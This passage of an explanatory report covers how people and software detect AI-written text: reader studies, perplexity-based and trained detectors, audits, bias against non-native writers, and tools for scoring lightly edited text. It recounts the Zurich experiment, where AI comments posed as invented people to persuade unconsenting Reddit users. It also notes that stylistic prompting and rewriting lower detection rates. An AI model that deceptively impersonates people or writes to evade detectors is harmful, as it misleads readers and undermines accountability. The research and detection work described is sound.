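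The feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, participants did worse the surer they were, and were right less than half the time when most confident. With it, high confidence went with high accuracy. For an editor this may be the more valuable gain, since a confident false accusation does more damage than saying you can't tell.

It is not obvious why feedback worked here but failed for Jakesch and colleagues. Their participants judged one profile at a time, which is harder than comparing two passages. Jakesch and colleagues had also trained their models to write such profiles, so the texts may have lacked the style that readers of ordinary chatbot prose can learn to recognize. Readers here still reached only 65% after 17 examples, well below the 93% reached by people who regularly work with AI text.

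### Becoming suspicious without a warning

Suspicion of AI is hard to measure because asking people about it can make them suspicious. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar avoided this problem in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) by having people read a message, such as a thank-you email from a friend or a nanny's job application, and rate the sender's sincerity, friendliness and other traits. They told some participants that a person had written the message, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about its origin, as in ordinary life. In a summary for the University of Michigan, Molnar says that the messages were AI-generated.

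*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, with 647 and 654 American adults. Participants thought much less of the sender if they knew that AI had written the message. Those who were told nothing about the source gave ratings as high as those who believed a person had written it, which suggests that they didn't suspect AI. The second experiment, seven months after the first, had the same result with different messages, including a dating profile and an apology for a cancelled dinner. Even people who were told that the source was uncertain gave ratings closer to those for a human sender than to those for a known AI user.

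The scenarios were hypothetical and the messages personal, so people may be warier of a politician's email than of a friend's. The method would also miss any suspicion too faint to affect the ratings. Still, people who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than anyone else, which suggests that suspicion may not grow with experience. Frequent users were also the people who judged so well in Russell and colleagues' experiment. Skill at recognising AI text apparently doesn't make people look for it, although someone who edits AI drafts for a living may differ from someone who just sends a lot of them.

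A tiny experiment that Ramos summarises suggests the same. Its 21 participants chatted in writing with either a chatbot or a person. Those who knew beforehand that they might be talking to a chatbot correctly identified their partner 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

Debates on political questions come closer to persuasive writing. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate in writing for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant, then asked whether their opponent was a human or an AI. About 75% of those who had faced GPT-4 said it was an AI (the true positive rate), but so did 48% of those who had faced a person (the false positive rate). Participants were therefore much worse at telling the two apart than the first figure alone suggests.

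The instructions told participants that their aim was to persuade, not to work out whether their opponent was an AI. This discouraged them from investigating but also alerted them to the possibility, so the result lies somewhere between judgment after a warning and spontaneous suspicion. Some of the false positives may have been correct, because the team removed 20 debates in which a human participant had clearly used AI but could have missed less obvious cases. People who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who thought they had debated a person, though it is unclear whether the belief caused the shift or the shift caused the belief.

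### The Reddit experiment

The largest test of whether people in a real debate suspect AI writing took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without the knowledge or consent of the members or moderators. Some of the accounts claimed to belong to particular kinds of people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

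In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments, and that no member raised the concern that AI might have written them. This suggests that readers who came to the forum to examine arguments closely missed AI comments for four months. But some members may have kept their doubts to themselves, because the forum forbids members to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, and the researchers did not ask members whether they had any.

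The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university that nobody had consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

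The researchers were right that a study of unprompted suspicion can't mention AI in its instructions, but they could still have asked for consent. People can agree to take part in a study of online discussion and learn about the AI afterwards, as often happens in psychology experiments. The study would be less realistic, since people who know they are in a study behave differently, but nobody would confide in an invented rape survivor without having agreed to take part in research.

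### The size of the audience

Some readers become suspicious unprompted, as the complaints about Jonathan Alpert's essay in the *New York Times* show. Whether anyone notices depends partly on how many people read the text. Suppose one reader in 50 (an invented figure) thinks to check for AI, and those who check are as good at recognising it as Russell and colleagues' experts were in the first round. If an AI-generated letter to an official has ten readers, the chance that any of them recognises it is about 17%. If an AI-generated article has 5,000 readers, at least one almost certainly will.

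But with 5,000 readers, there is also about a 96% chance that someone will wrongly accuse an author who had no help from AI. A single accusation from a large readership is so almost worthless as evidence, even if the accuser is skilled. An editor would learn more by asking five frequent users of AI to read the article separately and counting how many flag it.

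## What software can tell from the wording alone

Five experienced readers can settle one disputed article, but an official with 500 letters needs a faster method, and detectors can score that many texts in minutes. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, and others are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on fully AI-generated text, like version F of the pool article, as long as the text is a few hundred words of ordinary English. Many others are much worse, and some are useless.

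### Measuring predictability

A language model tends to pick words to which it gives high probability, so a similar model should also give high probability to the words in its text. A detector checks this by running a language model over the finished text and recording the probability the model gave each word, based on the words before it. Real detectors use tokens instead of words. Here are two ways to finish the sentence "The council should not close the", with invented probabilities.

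| Ending | Probability of each word | Score of each word | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pool this summer" | 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "pool on Maureen" | 1/2, 1/8, 1/256 | 1, 3, 8 | 4 | 16 |

A word's score is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach its probability, so a probability of 1/8 scores 3 and 1/256 scores 8. The average score is called the log-perplexity, and 2 raised to that power is the perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A detector that treats any perplexity below 8 as AI would flag the first ending and pass the second. Three words are too few to support a conclusion, and a real detector averages over the whole text.

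Perplexity alone is a poor test, partly because the detector never sees what the user asked for. If the resident's request to the chatbot mentions her neighbour Maureen, the chatbot will mention her too, and the name will look improbable to the detector. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Famous human documents can cause the opposite error, in which a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. The Declaration of Independence appears many times in a model's training data, so its wording is highly predictable to the model.

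One solution is to compare the text with altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, do this in four steps:

1. A small model replaces random two-word stretches of the text until it has changed about 15% of the words. It does this 100 times, producing 100 altered versions.
2. The detector computes how probable the original and each altered version are under the model suspected of writing the text.
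3. It subtracts the average log probability of the altered versions from that of the original and divides the result by their standard deviation.
4. If the result is above a chosen cut-off, it flags the text.

DetectGPT relies on the idea that a model builds text out of probable words, so almost any change makes the text less probable. A change to human text may make it more or less probable. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, an early open model, DetectGPT scored a random AI article above a random human one 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this type. But it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and OpenAI did not provide these for ChatGPT.

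Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, needs no access to the suspected model. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a baseline, which estimates how unpredictable a machine's own choices would have been at the same points in the text. The baseline comes from comparing the predictions of two closely related models. For example, the chatbot's article about Maureen might have a log-perplexity of 4 and a baseline of 5, because almost anything written about Maureen is hard to predict, giving a ratio of 0.8. An article that the resident wrote herself might also have a log-perplexity of 4 but a baseline of 3.8, giving a ratio of about 1.05. Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9, so it would flag only the chatbot's article, even though both have the same perplexity. The capybara passage scored 0.73. In the original tests, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging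 one human text in 10,000.

### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns to distinguish human from AI writing by adjusting itself on many labelled examples, rather than by using a formula for predictability. It can learn the wrong difference, though. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI ones were essays, it could get a perfect score just by recognising essays.

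In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company avoids this. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human document they trained on, a language model wrote a counterpart on the same topic and at about the same length. For example, the counterpart to a restaurant review covered the same restaurant and had the same star rating and word count.

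Adding more random pairs stopped helping after about 40,000 human and AI examples per genre, because most of the new ones were too easy to classify. So Emi and Spero ran the half-trained classifier over the rest of their human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI. They had a model write a counterpart to each, added both to the training set, and trained again, repeating this until the classifier stopped improving. The false positive rate on human documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for news articles it fell from 0.55% to 0.001%.

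A newer option is to ask a general-purpose chatbot. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, which later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The author was cleared of misconduct. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that *Granta*'s approach would have worked a few months later. The researchers tested current models with a single prompt on 36,427 documents, including news, student essays and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's version 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. With the same prompt, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right only 55% of the time on a smaller sample. One of the researchers works for Pangram, and some of these public texts may have been in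 the chatbots' training data. However, on 200 stories from after the models' training, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

Chatbots may detect AI help even in version B, where the AI supplied the arguments and the resident wrote every word. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. All three almost never did so for fully human texts. But a plot invented by a model is probably easier to recognise than the case for a swimming pool, which thousands of people have made in much the same way.

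### An independent audit

Companies that sell detectors publish their own accuracy figures, often from private data. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran the most useful outside check. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, Amazon reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas ran all the texts through three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and through RoBERTa, a free detector that OpenAI had trained on output from its old GPT-2 model.

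Each detector gives a text a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a text counts as AI. Raising the cut-off produces fewer false positives (human texts flagged as AI) but misses more AI texts. The same score means different things on different detectors, so comparing them all at 0.5 can mislead. Jabarian and Imas propose that the user first set a cap on the false positive rate, then adjust each detector's cut-off to stay within it and compare how much AI text each one misses.

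| Detector | Human passages flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 | AI passages missed at a cut-off of 0.5 | AI passages missed under a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

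Each range runs from the model that the detector caught most often to the one it caught least often. RoBERTa looks excellent in the third column only because it flagged nearly everything, as its results under the cap show. GPTZero's 100% has a different cause. It gave its highest scores to about 14 of the 1,992 human passages, so no cut-off could bring its false positive rate below 0.7% without letting every AI text through. Under a 1% cap, it does better than Originality.ai on three of the four models. Which of the two is better therefore depends on how many false accusations an editor will tolerate.

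Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on wrong flags, but their audit is too small to test a cap that strict, because one wrong flag among its 1,992 human passages is already a rate of 0.05%. They also set the cut-offs on the same passages they used for testing, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new text. A newspaper has thousands of articles from before ChatGPT in its archive, so it could set the cut-off on half of them and check it on the rest.

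Errors varied with genre and length. The next table uses the cut-offs Jabarian and Imas chose as best for each detector in each genre. The first figure in each cell is the share of human passages flagged. The second is the share of AI passages missed, counting only the model whose passages that detector missed most.

| Genre | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
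| News | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |

Reviews are the most persuasive of these genres and had some of the highest error rates, but they were also the shortest, so the audit can't separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of length.

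### Current models and persuasive text

The audit's four models are all out of date now. In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors, at their default settings, on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also tested them on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established writers and split evenly between blogs, fiction and science. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Of the 297 passages the models wrote from short, plain requests, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

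The detectors did worse when the same models wrote in a less generic style. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. On blog posts, the genre closest to opinion writing, they missed 4%, 6% and 19% respectively, and on scientific text they missed about a quarter or more. Rewriting an AI text also lowers detection rates, by much more for some detectors than for others.

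There are fewer direct tests on persuasive text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write opinion articles, news articles and stories, and asked chatbots which company's model had written each one. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no chatbot scored above 35% for the other eight companies. So AI opinion articles still have a recognisable style, and it differs between companies. But the chatbots only had to name the company behind texts already known to be AI-generated, whereas an editor doesn't know whether AI wrote a text.

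Pangram wrongly flagged 0.10% of the old opinion articles, and false positives were also rare on university application essays, which argue for admitting their author. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low rates for both GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, as long as only a verdict of "AI" counts. Including "mixed" verdicts raised Pangram's rate considerably. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. The same would apply to a columnist whose every article goes through a detector.

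Researchers have so far relied on results from other genres when using detectors on campaign messages. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses Pangram to estimate how much campaign text is AI-generated, citing its low error rates elsewhere and its strength on texts of more than 100 words written in full sentences. Many campaign texts are shorter than that.

### Short texts, unfamiliar genres and new models

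Short texts are hard to classify because a single word can have a large effect on the score. In a three-word ending, one "Maureen" decides the score, while in a 300-word article it hardly matters. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words separately. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human passages, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. They missed up to 22% and 44% of the AI news passages, respectively, but there seem to have been only nine of these per model, so the figures amount to two and four misses. The test may also have been too easy in places, since in one of the published examples Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write the passage. An AI-written two-line comment to a regulator would probably be harder to detect.

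Detectors also lose accuracy on kinds of text that were missing from their training. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that classifiers were nearly perfect on new texts from the collection they had trained on, but much worse on other genres and on text from other AI models. Emi and Spero measured the effect by leaving all email out of Pangram's training. When tested on emails from the energy company Enron, it then flagged 0.8% of the human messages and missed about 2% of the AI ones. After training on most of the Enron emails, it made no errors on 1,000 that they had held back. The earlier false positive rate is still low, but it is 40 times the 0.02% that they report overall.

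*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period when AI text should have been rare. But it caught only about 71% of the AI-generated texts in a non-English set.

Each new model writes differently, which can make its text harder to detect. Emi and Spero report that GPTZero and Originality.ai both largely failed on GPT-4 in their tests, run not long after its release. Statistical detectors, which nobody retrains, have had the most trouble keeping up. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on reviews of scientific papers. Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, was nearly perfect on an easy subset of the AI reviews, but the free statistical detectors could not detect reviews that newer models wrote from varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero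 did much better.

Even Pangram and GPTZero can disagree on real newspaper articles, where nobody knows for certain whether AI was used. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. Either GPTZero missed about a fifth of the AI articles, or some of Pangram's flags were wrong, or both. Desai and colleagues' experiment, like most tests on texts of known origin, suggests that Pangram's flags are rarely wrong, so GPTZero's misses are the likelier explanation.

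### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they are biased against people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that the detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated but were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The researchers attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. They reasoned that people with a limited vocabulary use common words in common patterns, which are easy to predict. To test this, they had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, and the detectors then flagged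 many more of them.

Better detectors have largely removed this effect on English learners' essays. Emi and Spero tested Pangram on the 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training, and it flagged none. It flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about 5 of 5,600 by university students in Asia. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the samples are large. The training set included 165,000 texts by English learners, which would explain the result. An updated GPTZero still flagged 7 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

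*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an English editing company between 2018 and 2025. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for the simplest perplexity-style methods, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25%. Some of these errors come from the detectors' cut-offs rather than the writers' English. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows that GLTR, one of the simple methods, flags 99% of human texts in a general collection at a cut-off of 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95. Such a detector can therefore flag nearly all human writing unless its cut-off is first set on texts known to be human.

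Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a native-speaking professional had edited. Editing lowered the false positive rate of a classifier called MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. If the detectors were only flagging non-native English, both rates should have fallen. The study has no native-speaking authors for comparison, so it can't measure the size of any bias, but it shows that polish itself affects some detectors, and in opposite directions.

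Non-native writing is not more predictable than native writing in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, so a perplexity detector would tend to flag the learners' essays as AI-written less often. For an official reading letters in English from immigrants, the practical danger is relying on a free website whose method is unknown and whose cut-off is unchecked.

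### Advertised and tested accuracy

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, brought a case against Workado, a company that sold a detector of this kind. Workado charged $49 a month for its AI Content Detector, aimed it largely at marketers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it only on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, although Workado claimed that the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98.3% came from the students' results on academic writing, and Workado ran no tests of its own on marketing text. The students had also published results on other kinds of text, where the best accuracy was 74.5% and the model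 caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", and the FTC announcement gave 53% as its accuracy on general text. The comparison slightly understates how well the students' model performed, because the 53% is the share of AI-generated texts it flagged, and a coin would also flag half of the human texts. If the 74.5% figure comes from the same test and half of its texts were human, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of them. If so, a flag was some evidence that a text was AI-generated, but a clean result was very little evidence that a human wrote it. A marketer who used Workado to check freelancers' copy would have missed nearly half of the AI-generated texts.

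The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025. The order binds only Workado and forbids it to make claims about any AI detector without competent and reliable evidence, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company must also publish a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim.

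Even a very good detector can be less accurate in practice than advertised. Pangram has advertised "99.98%+ accuracy" in more than 20 languages. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, it was about 99% accurate at a cut-off of 0.5, with human and AI passages weighted equally, and all of its errors there were AI passages it labelled human. The higher figure may come from the 0.02% false positive rate in Emi and Spero's report, in which case it leaves out AI texts. An editor choosing a detector should ask for its false positive rate and true positive rate, both measured on texts like the ones the newspaper receives.

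## Lightly edited and mixed text

People ask chatbots to revise their writing more often than to write it for them, so a newspaper probably receives more articles like versions C and D than like version F. Yet many detectors label text only as human or AI, and neither label fits a draft that a person wrote and a chatbot revised. Detectors designed to account for AI editing now identify it fairly well, at least in the kinds of writing they were trained on. They are much worse at identifying whether the person or the chatbot wrote the first draft, which is often what an editor most wants to know.

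### Detectors with only two answers

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how ordinary detectors respond to polished text. They started with 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news reports, game reviews, scientific abstracts and TED talks. They had five models polish each text to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", or change a set share of its words, from 1% to 75%. They dropped versions whose meaning had changed too much and ran about 15,000 samples through twelve detectors. The table shows the share of samples flagged as AI, averaged across the detectors.

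| Model that did the polishing | Extremely minor | Minor | Slightly major | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 25% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 31% | 38% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 38% | 48% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 45% | 44% | 50% |

By a standard count of edits, GPT-4o changed about 15% of a text for the lightest polish and 65% for the heaviest, but the share of texts that detectors flagged rose only from 28% to 32%. With DeepSeek-V3, heavier polish led to fewer flags. Individual detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts that GPT-4o had polished least.

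In one sample of the lightest polish, GPT-4o took a blogger's post about moving house and watching films late at night, capitalised each "i", added some commas and put the film titles in italics. Version C of the swimming pool article is edited in almost exactly the same way. The detectors flagged 28% of such texts. An editor who allows grammar correction would regard those flags as false accusations, while one who bans all use of AI would regard the other 72% as misses, so neither could use these detectors to enforce a rule.

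The figures probably overstate how often customers of commercial detectors would see such flags. Saha and Feizi set each detector's cut-off to maximize accuracy on 300 human and 300 AI texts, which made some cut-offs very low, such as 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero. At those settings, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65% of the texts that Llama 2 had polished least.

The paper's comparison with unedited text also seems to contain a mistake. It reports that the average detector flagged about 7% of the 300 human originals, but many of the individual rates give a whole number of texts only if the denominator is all 600 texts. If the paper did divide by 600, the true average is about 14%, and GPT-4o's lightest polish doubled the number of flags instead of quadrupling it.

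Saha and Feizi found that detectors flagged text polished by Llama 2 most often. This may simply be because Llama 2 put far more machine wording into the text, though they conclude that detectors are biased against older and smaller models. When they asked Llama 2 to change 1% of the words, it changed about 39% of the text, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. A resident who asks a weak free chatbot to fix her commas may get back a rewritten article without noticing, and a detector would then be right to flag it.

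### Scoring the amount of editing

Thai and colleagues built EditLens, a detector that scores how much an AI model changed a text. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram, which has since put the method into its product.

The researchers began with human reviews, news articles, educational web pages and short fiction written before chatbots. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) edited these texts in response to 303 requests, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more persuasive. The models also wrote a counterpart to each text from scratch. Software then compared every edited version with its original and scored it from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI), using the measures of editing described earlier. Finally, the researchers trained a language model on 60,000 examples to predict the score from the finished text alone, so it had to learn to recognize signs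 of editing in the wording.

The best version estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four levels of editing, then uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average. If the levels are scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the text's score is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43. A detector with only two labels would have to classify the same text as either human or AI.

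Thai and colleagues deliberately trained EditLens to ignore very small edits. They counted a text as unedited if the embedding distance was at most the 0.03 mentioned earlier, or if no more than about 6% of the phrases lacked a close match in the original. EditLens therefore learned to call most articles like version C human, and its accuracy figures do not show whether anyone could detect proofreading.

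In the main test, detectors sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The researchers report F1, which combines the share of a class's texts that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. For example, if there are 100 AI-edited texts and a detector labels 90 texts AI-edited, 80 of them correctly, it has found 80% of the edited texts and 89% of its labels are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either number is low, and here it is 84 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so poor results on edited text lower it even when results on human text are good.

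| Detector | Macro-F1 | F1 on human text | F1 on AI-edited text | F1 on AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.4 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| GPTZero | 72.7 | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| Pangram | 69.5 | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |
| Binoculars | 50.1 | 54.7 | 37.4 | 58.4 |

EditLens outperforms GPTZero and Pangram mainly on edited text, since all three are good at recognising AI-generated text. But the test favours EditLens. The test texts came from the same collections and the same three models as EditLens's training data, although the editing requests were new. The version of Pangram tested was built to classify text as human or AI and almost always gave a score close to 0 or 1, so the researchers had to define a middle class using scores that rarely fell in the middle.

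EditLens did somewhat worse on text from a genre and a model left out of its training. Its macro-F1 fell to 86.6 on emails and to 85.0 on texts from Llama 3.3. The email result is encouraging for anyone reading letters to officials. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could lower the score further.

*MixDetect* independently tested a smaller version of EditLens, released by Thai and colleagues, on the same three sets of texts. This version got a macro-F1 of 88.1 on the main test and 86.0 on the Llama texts, close to the published results for the full-size model, but only 67.4 on emails. The smaller model may generalise less well than the full-size one, but the 19-point gap is a reason to test any such detector on a newspaper's own articles before trusting it.

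EditLens's scores follow the amount of editing fairly well. On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, the correlation between the score and the amount of text changed was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for Pangram. When a model edited the same human text five times in a row, the average score rose each time. Among the Grammarly edits, made with nine standard requests on 197 human texts, "Fix any mistakes" received the lowest score, as it had in the direct comparison with the originals.

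The researchers also tested EditLens on Beemo, a collection of chatbot answers that expert editors had revised. The score fell after the human edits in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. This is the correct result, because less of the model's wording remained. But it means that an article the resident drafted and a chatbot reworked can get the same score, such as 0.6, as one a chatbot drafted and the resident reworked. A newspaper that accepts help with prose but not AI-written articles would want to print the first and reject the second.

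### Who wrote the first draft?

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, tried to tell these two cases apart by examining a text's organisation as well as its wording. Their detector, RACE, relies on the idea that an editor mostly changes the wording and leaves the order of the argument alone. It divides a text into clauses and links them by function, such as giving a cause, drawing a contrast or attributing a claim to a source.

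The human texts in their data contained more attribution (who said something) and more references to time. The AI texts contained more elaboration, in which a clause expands on the one before it. The resident might write, "The council's own survey found that most families use the pool, and two years ago the mayor promised to keep it open." A chatbot given only the topic might write that the pool is a vital resource, and then that it offers exercise, friendship and a sense of belonging. If the chatbot only polished the resident's sentence, it would probably keep the survey and the mayor's promise.

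The difference is small. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of links, human originals had an average similarity of 0.92 to their polished versions and 0.84 to AI texts. The scores varied by about 0.1 within each group, so many individual texts would look equally close to both. RACE also relies only partly on structure. When the researchers removed the information about how clauses relate, the share of polished human texts it detected fell from 83.6% to 78.2%, so wording still accounts for most of its success.

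RACE sorts texts into four classes. The researchers set a cut-off for each class that would let in no more than 1% of texts from the other three. At those cut-offs, RACE correctly identified 99.0% of the human texts, 83.6% of the polished human texts, 74.2% of the AI-generated texts and 75.4% of the AI drafts that people or grammar tools had revised. RACE averaged 83.1% across the classes, and the best competing method averaged 79.7%.

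These results also depended on training RACE on the genre it was tested on. When the researchers left one genre out of training and then tested RACE on it, the average score across the four classes fell to 76% for scientific papers, 60% for essays, 44% for news and 31% for creative writing. Opinion articles have something in common with both essays and news, so a newspaper using RACE as it stands might expect a score of around 50%. Li and colleagues advise against acting on its results without a manual check.

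A 2025 competition produced broader and more discouraging results. PAN, a long-running series of contests in authorship analysis, asked teams to sort 140,756 texts into six kinds of human and AI collaboration. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that 22 teams entered and the best system reached a macro-F1 of 65. The table shows how that system did on each kind of text.

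| Kind of text | Share that the best system labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 63% |
| Human-written, then polished by a model | 85% |
| AI-written, then disguised by a model | 68% |
| Begun by a person, continued by a model | 74% |
| Passages by both | 95% |
| AI-written, then edited by a person | 2% |

The system labelled a third of the human texts, 11,531 of 34,509, as human text polished by a model. It correctly identified only 61 of the 2,557 AI drafts that people had edited. It labelled 1,002 of the edited AI drafts as polished human text and another 425 as fully human, so it wrongly attributed the first draft to a person in more than half of the cases.

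The poor results are partly due to the training data, in which only 1,368 of nearly 289,000 examples were AI drafts edited by people. The organisers also ranked teams by how much of each class they found, so the teams had less reason to avoid false accusations than a newspaper would. The seventh-placed team labelled 88% of the human texts correctly, but only 69% of the polished ones. With more examples and stricter cut-offs, a system could surely do better than 2%, as RACE did on a smaller and easier collection.

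The organisers also included 1,115 texts from their own work, such as emails, administrative letters, reports and reviews. They had polished human drafts with GPT-4o and then edited the results by hand. No system labelled more than 48% of these texts correctly, and the overall winner labelled 40% correctly. Of the mixed-text tests covered here, this one is the closest to a letter to an official, and its results are among the worst.

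### Which words did the model change?

An editor may care more about how a particular passage was written than about how the whole article was. The resident might have written the first half of her article and asked a chatbot to write the rest. In the PAN competition, the two best systems recognised about 74% of texts like this, but most others recognised less than a third.

In the same competition, the best system caught 95% of the texts that contained both human and AI passages. But all 12,500 test examples came from one collection, in which a single small model had written the AI sentences. The systems may have learned to recognise that model, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do on an article that mixes the resident's sentences with those of a current chatbot.

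*MixDetect* (2026) goes further and judges each word. It aligned the human texts in EditLens's data with their edited versions, labelled each word in the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted, and scored substitutions by how much the meaning had shifted. It then trained a model to estimate, for each word of a finished text, how likely it is that AI editing affected the word and how large the edit was. The share of affected words is the scope of the editing, the average size of the edits is its intensity, and the product of the two is an overall score.

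| Invented example | Scope | Intensity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot lightly smoothed most of the resident's sentences | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
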